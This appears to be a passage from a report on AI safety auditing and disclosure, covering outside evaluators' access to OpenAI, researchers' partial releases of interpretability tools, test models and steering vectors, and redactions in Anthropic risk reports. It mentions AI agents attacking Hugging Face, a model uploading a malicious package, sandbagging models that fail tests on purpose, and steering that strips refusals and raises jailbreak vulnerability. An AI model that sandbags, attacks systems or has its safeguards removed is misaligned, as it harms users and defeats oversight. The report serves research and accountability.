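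The critics are right that OpenAI has not met Altman's commitment, since Transluce itself describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz agrees but is glad that the programme exists, because nobody forced OpenAI to create it. Transluce plans a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, though the details aren't final. That assessment should show whether the pilot is a first step or the limit of what OpenAI will allow.

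The restrictions on talking to staff look worse after OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in October. The company cited a "breach of trust", according to the Associated Press, and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

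Korbak, Wang and Balesni dispute this in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR when it investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. The letter maintains that Korbak tried to follow the policies as they stood while OpenAI was still writing them. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, and believed that senior leaders supported this. Wang still had access to an executive's email from before, opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking to the press.

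Outsiders can't tell from these accounts whether anyone broke a rule. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by someone who helps AI whistleblowers, treats the dismissals as a warning about self-policing. That warning doesn't really depend on who is right, because an evaluator inside a company relies on employees to point out what it has missed, and employees who have just seen colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute over sensitive information may keep quiet.

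Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors much more limited access. OpenAI signed METR again about five weeks later, so the first fear has not come true. Critics of the November terms describe something close to the limited access they feared, although OpenAI may have wanted narrow terms anyway. The letter also asked the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The new protocols partly do this for the embedded assessors, who may talk with approved employees but need OpenAI's involvement to talk with others.

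## What researchers release and what they withhold

Most researchers have no agreement with a developer, so they can study only what others make public. Besides written findings, an interpretability project can produce code, trained tools, steering vectors, test models and transcripts. Researchers often release only some of these.

### Tools for reading activations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for open-weight models and worked with the interpretability platform Neuronpedia to set up a web page where people can try them without running them on their own computers. They announced no public NLA for Claude, although the paper's main results come from Claude models.

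Anthropic is unlikely to release an NLA for Claude, because the verbalizer starts as a copy of the model under study and anyone who downloaded it would have a modified copy of Claude. Anthropic could instead keep both models on its own servers and offer a service that takes in text and returns explanations.

The NLAs that outsiders can test also differ from the ones Anthropic uses in audits. In the second stage of training, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave chat data half of the total weight for the open models, but gave it no extra weight for Claude. Outside groups found high rates of false claims in the released NLAs, which is good evidence about the method, but the rates may differ for the Claude versions.

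Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are easier to release because they contain a dictionary of directions and no copy of the model. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope provides SAEs for the open-weight Gemma models, and Goodfire has released one for Llama 3.3 70B. Sheshadri and colleagues used Goodfire's SAE on their replication of the chocolate-adding model. An SAE for a closed model would be of little use to outsiders because they can't access the model's activations.

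### Models with planted faults

Researchers have released their test models most freely. Sheshadri and colleagues released the 56 models in AuditBench, along with the auditing agent and the evaluation framework, so that other groups can test new tools under the same conditions. They want auditing to become "a quantitative, iterative science". They also built a second version of the collection on another open-weight model, Qwen3-32B.

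Sheshadri and colleagues released their replication of the chocolate-adding model with its training data, including the fictional documents from the original game. They argued that auditing research needs more public test models, since methods developed on the original had later informed audits of real models. They also replaced reinforcement learning with a simpler kind of training, partly because reinforcement learning can need complex infrastructure that open-source software supports poorly. The simpler training should make the model easier for others to rebuild.

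Taylor and colleagues released their sandbagging models and a playable demonstration of their auditing game, but only "select" transcripts and results. Other researchers can produce new transcripts from the models, so the selection matters less than it would for a closed model, although they can't recreate everything the auditors tried during the game.

These releases carry little risk of direct misuse. A version of Llama that flatters people or recommends films is no more dangerous than the public model it came from. The data for concealment training is riskier to release, because somebody could adapt it to hide a real fault. But they would also need to control the training of a model that other people use, and anyone in that position could probably write the data without help. Contamination is a more likely problem, since later models may be trained on the fictional documents and learn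 to recognise the test.

### Steering vectors

Steering vectors are harder to release safely because they can be reversed. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) acknowledges that reversing a direction that makes a model safer may make the model less safe. A researcher therefore can't publish the protective vector without also giving away its reverse. The paper recommends that practical systems also use separate safeguards to check a model's output, but someone running a private copy can leave those out.

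Some researchers consider the risk acceptable. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), which presents a way to reduce toxic output, describes dual use as a concern for every steering method and expects such work to do more good than harm. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) calls the additional risk from its own framework "insignificant" compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Neither paper measures the risk. Fine-tuning did the most damage in tests of tampering on open-weight models, which supports the comparison in terms of possible damage. But the comparison leaves out the convenience of editing a model's internals, which probably helps explain why this has become the most common way to remove refusals from models on Hugging Face.

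Other researchers withhold part of their work. *Memory Inception* (2026) releases only code, evaluation scripts and benchmark materials, not a ready-made service for steering models covertly. It recommends access controls, logs and human review for sensitive steering files. Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, release no models, datasets or steering pipelines aimed at harmful attributes. They gave up very little by this restriction, since they studied only sentiment, topic and style. They acknowledge that someone with access to a model's internals could use the same kind of steering to make its output deceptive but still fluent.

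The most instructive case is *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026), because the withheld material had a demonstrated harmful effect. Goyal and Daumé steered four open-weight models of 2 to 8 billion parameters to stop them refusing harmless requests, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. This mostly worked, and the models still refused most plainly worded harmful requests. But they became more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round safeguards. On a scale where 1 is completely safe, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.55 under jailbreaks before steering and between 0.25 and 0.36 afterwards, depending on the method.

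There is good reason to publish this finding, because a developer who tested only ordinary harmful requests would have missed it. Goyal and Daumé decided to share all the code needed to replicate their results, but not the "specific intervention parameters that could weaken deployed models' safeguards". They also reported only aggregate safety scores, without examples of the models' harmful answers.

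### Whether partial withholding works

Withholding an item protects people only to the extent that it is hard to recreate. Goyal and Daumé used 256 training and 100 validation examples from public datasets, and their models are small enough to run on one graphics processor (GPU). With the released code, a competent programmer could probably recreate a withheld vector within a day, though other items would take much more work.

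| Withheld item | What an outsider would need to recreate it |
|---|---|
| Steering vector for a small open-weight model | A few hundred public examples and one GPU |
| Activation oracle for an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters | About 90 GPU-hours |
| NLA for Gemma 3 27B | About 576 GPU-hours for the second stage of training, plus the first stage |
| NLA or steering vector for a closed model | Access to the model's internals |
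| Transcript of a real incident | No reliable way to recreate it |

Based on the training time that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported, the training stage for Gemma would cost $1,440 at an illustrative price of $2.50 per GPU-hour. A university laboratory and many attackers could afford that.

How hard it is for the average person to recreate a vector is a poor guide to the risk, because only one person has to succeed. That person can upload the vector, or a model already modified with it, for everyone else to use. Most downloads of modified models on Hugging Face come from a few accounts, so most people who use these models evidently don't make them.

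Even a temporary delay can be worth having, depending on how long the weakness stays exploitable. Let d be the delay that withholding gains and L the time for which attackers could otherwise use the weakness. If they would do harm at a steady rate, the share of harm prevented is

share = d / L, up to a maximum of 1

Suppose a closed model has a weakness that the developer can repair in seven days. Delaying disclosure by seven days prevents all the harm, and delaying it by one day prevents about 14%. If the weakness is instead in an open-weight model that people will keep using for a year, and the copies can't be repaired, a one-day delay prevents only about 0.3% of the harm, and preventing half would take six months. A short delay is therefore most valuable when the developer can use it to repair the model.

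By this measure, Goyal and Daumé's withholding probably prevents very little harm. It hinders other researchers very little as well, because they too can make the vectors themselves. They can also generate new answers to check the automated safety scores, which readers can't judge without examples. The policy seems reasonable as long as nobody treats it as a strong safeguard.

### Downloads, hosted tools and platforms

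A hosted tool is easier to withdraw than a download. Neuronpedia can change or close its page for NLAs, but neither it nor Anthropic can retrieve the NLAs that people have already downloaded. Nor can anyone retrieve a steering vector or modified model after people download it. Shutting down a hosted tool ends access to the tool if the underlying model is closed, but if the model is open-weight and the tool's code is public, the shutdown mostly inconveniences people who don't have the hardware to run the tool themselves.

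The checklist that accompanies *Memory Inception* recommends that researchers who release high-risk models include safeguards, such as usage guidelines, access restrictions or safety filters. It also acknowledges that effective safeguards are difficult to provide. For example, usage guidelines don't stop people who intend to ignore them.

Hosting platforms could do more to limit the distribution of models with their refusals removed. A few accounts supply most of the downloads, so removing those accounts would probably make the modified models harder for casual users to find. It would not affect copies already downloaded, and the same people could open new accounts or move to other platforms.

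A broad ban on models trained to misbehave would also cover models used in useful research. AuditBench includes models that favour one country's interests or deceive their users about their habits, and the sandbagging models deliberately fail tests. To exempt them, a platform would have to consider what a model can help people do and why somebody uploaded it, which is much harder to check than whether the model has been modified.

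### The case for open tools

The best evidence in favor of openness is what outsiders learned by testing the public NLAs. Anthropic had already acknowledged in its paper that NLAs invent details, but a company has less reason than its critics to look for the worst results.

Restricting tools would also concentrate power in the companies that train the strongest models, which already have the best access to those models' internals. If these companies kept the tools private, outsiders would have to accept their accounts of what the models represent, and smaller developers would have fewer ways to check their own models. The restriction would do little to stop a well-funded attacker, who could afford to train an NLA.

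This argument is strongest for general tools. A file that removes a particular model's safeguards does little to help outsiders hold a developer to account, and people can study the weakness without the file. Open tools also leave much of the imbalance in place, because nobody outside Anthropic can apply an NLA to Claude without the company's help.

### Transcripts of real incidents

With its September assessment of the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic released the transcript of the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package, so that others could build on the analysis. Readers can use the transcript to check Anthropic's interpretation, such as the claim that the model's reasoning clearly labelled the evidence as real in only three places, but they can't check what the NLA found, because that requires the activations.

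In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic for more information on questions it considered not fully answered, including what task prompts the models had received, what their reasoning showed, and which models and period the company's review of 141,006 test runs had covered. The last question matters because readers need to know how thoroughly a company searched to judge its claim that it found only a few incidents.

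### Redactions in risk reports

Developers also withhold parts of their written findings. Anthropic (2025) said it had redacted text from a pilot risk report when publishing it would directly increase the risk of misuse, or would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. METR and an internal team saw all the redacted text, and Anthropic asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. The company gave much the same reasons in 2026 for redacting its sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6.

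Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, lists four reasons for redaction: legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. The list is explicitly incomplete, so the company can redact for other reasons. Anthropic says it will disclose every redaction and try to justify each one briefly, but warns that many justifications will be very general. One entry on the contents page of its February 2026 Risk Report reads only "[Appendix redacted]", so readers learn that an appendix exists but not what it is about.

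An outside reviewer who has seen the full text can partly make up for what is withheld. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* is based on a version of the February report with five passages that the public version lacks, and on answers to more than two dozen questions. The evaluators tried to indicate where their conclusions depended on non-public evidence.

Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that a reader of the public version couldn't meaningfully assess its conclusions. A model is highly capable if it could replace the company's entire research staff at competitive cost or has dramatically accelerated AI progress. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls this threshold "a very high bar". A heavily redacted report on a less capable model therefore needs no outside review unless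 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of Anthropic's oversight bodies, requests one.

When a full review takes place, the reviewer sees everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons. The reviewer then publishes an opinion on whether the redactions were justified and whether any are relevant to its disagreements with the company. Anthropic also shares the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version is misleading. Readers can therefore learn whether someone who examined the evidence reached a different conclusion, even though they can't examine it themselves.

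Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report includes an unusual criticism of its own redactions, written by one of the company's models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal documents and messages and asked it whether a draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. The model's review described the draft as largely faithful but objected that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident that was among the most informative about alignment. The review suggested publishing an abstracted version and concluded that "the public record is poorer for its absence". Anthropic published the criticism and called it fair, but kept the incident redacted.

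A review by one of the company's own models can't replace an independent one, as the model's review stated. Its suggestion is still sensible, because an account without names, dates or technical details could show readers what kind of misbehaviour occurred and how serious it was, which is most of what they need to judge an alignment claim.

Despite its redactions, the same report disclosed an embarrassing failure. For eleven months, filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, which about 50,000 people could use. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) welcomed how much the company had revealed voluntarily and judged the report moderately good news, presuming that Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it".

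Rules about redaction can't fully justify that presumption, because they apply only to text that already exists. The filters were already off when Anthropic published its February report, but The Next Web notes that the report did not cover the feedback platforms as a source of risk. It therefore had no passage about them to redact, and readers saw no redaction that would alert them to the omission.
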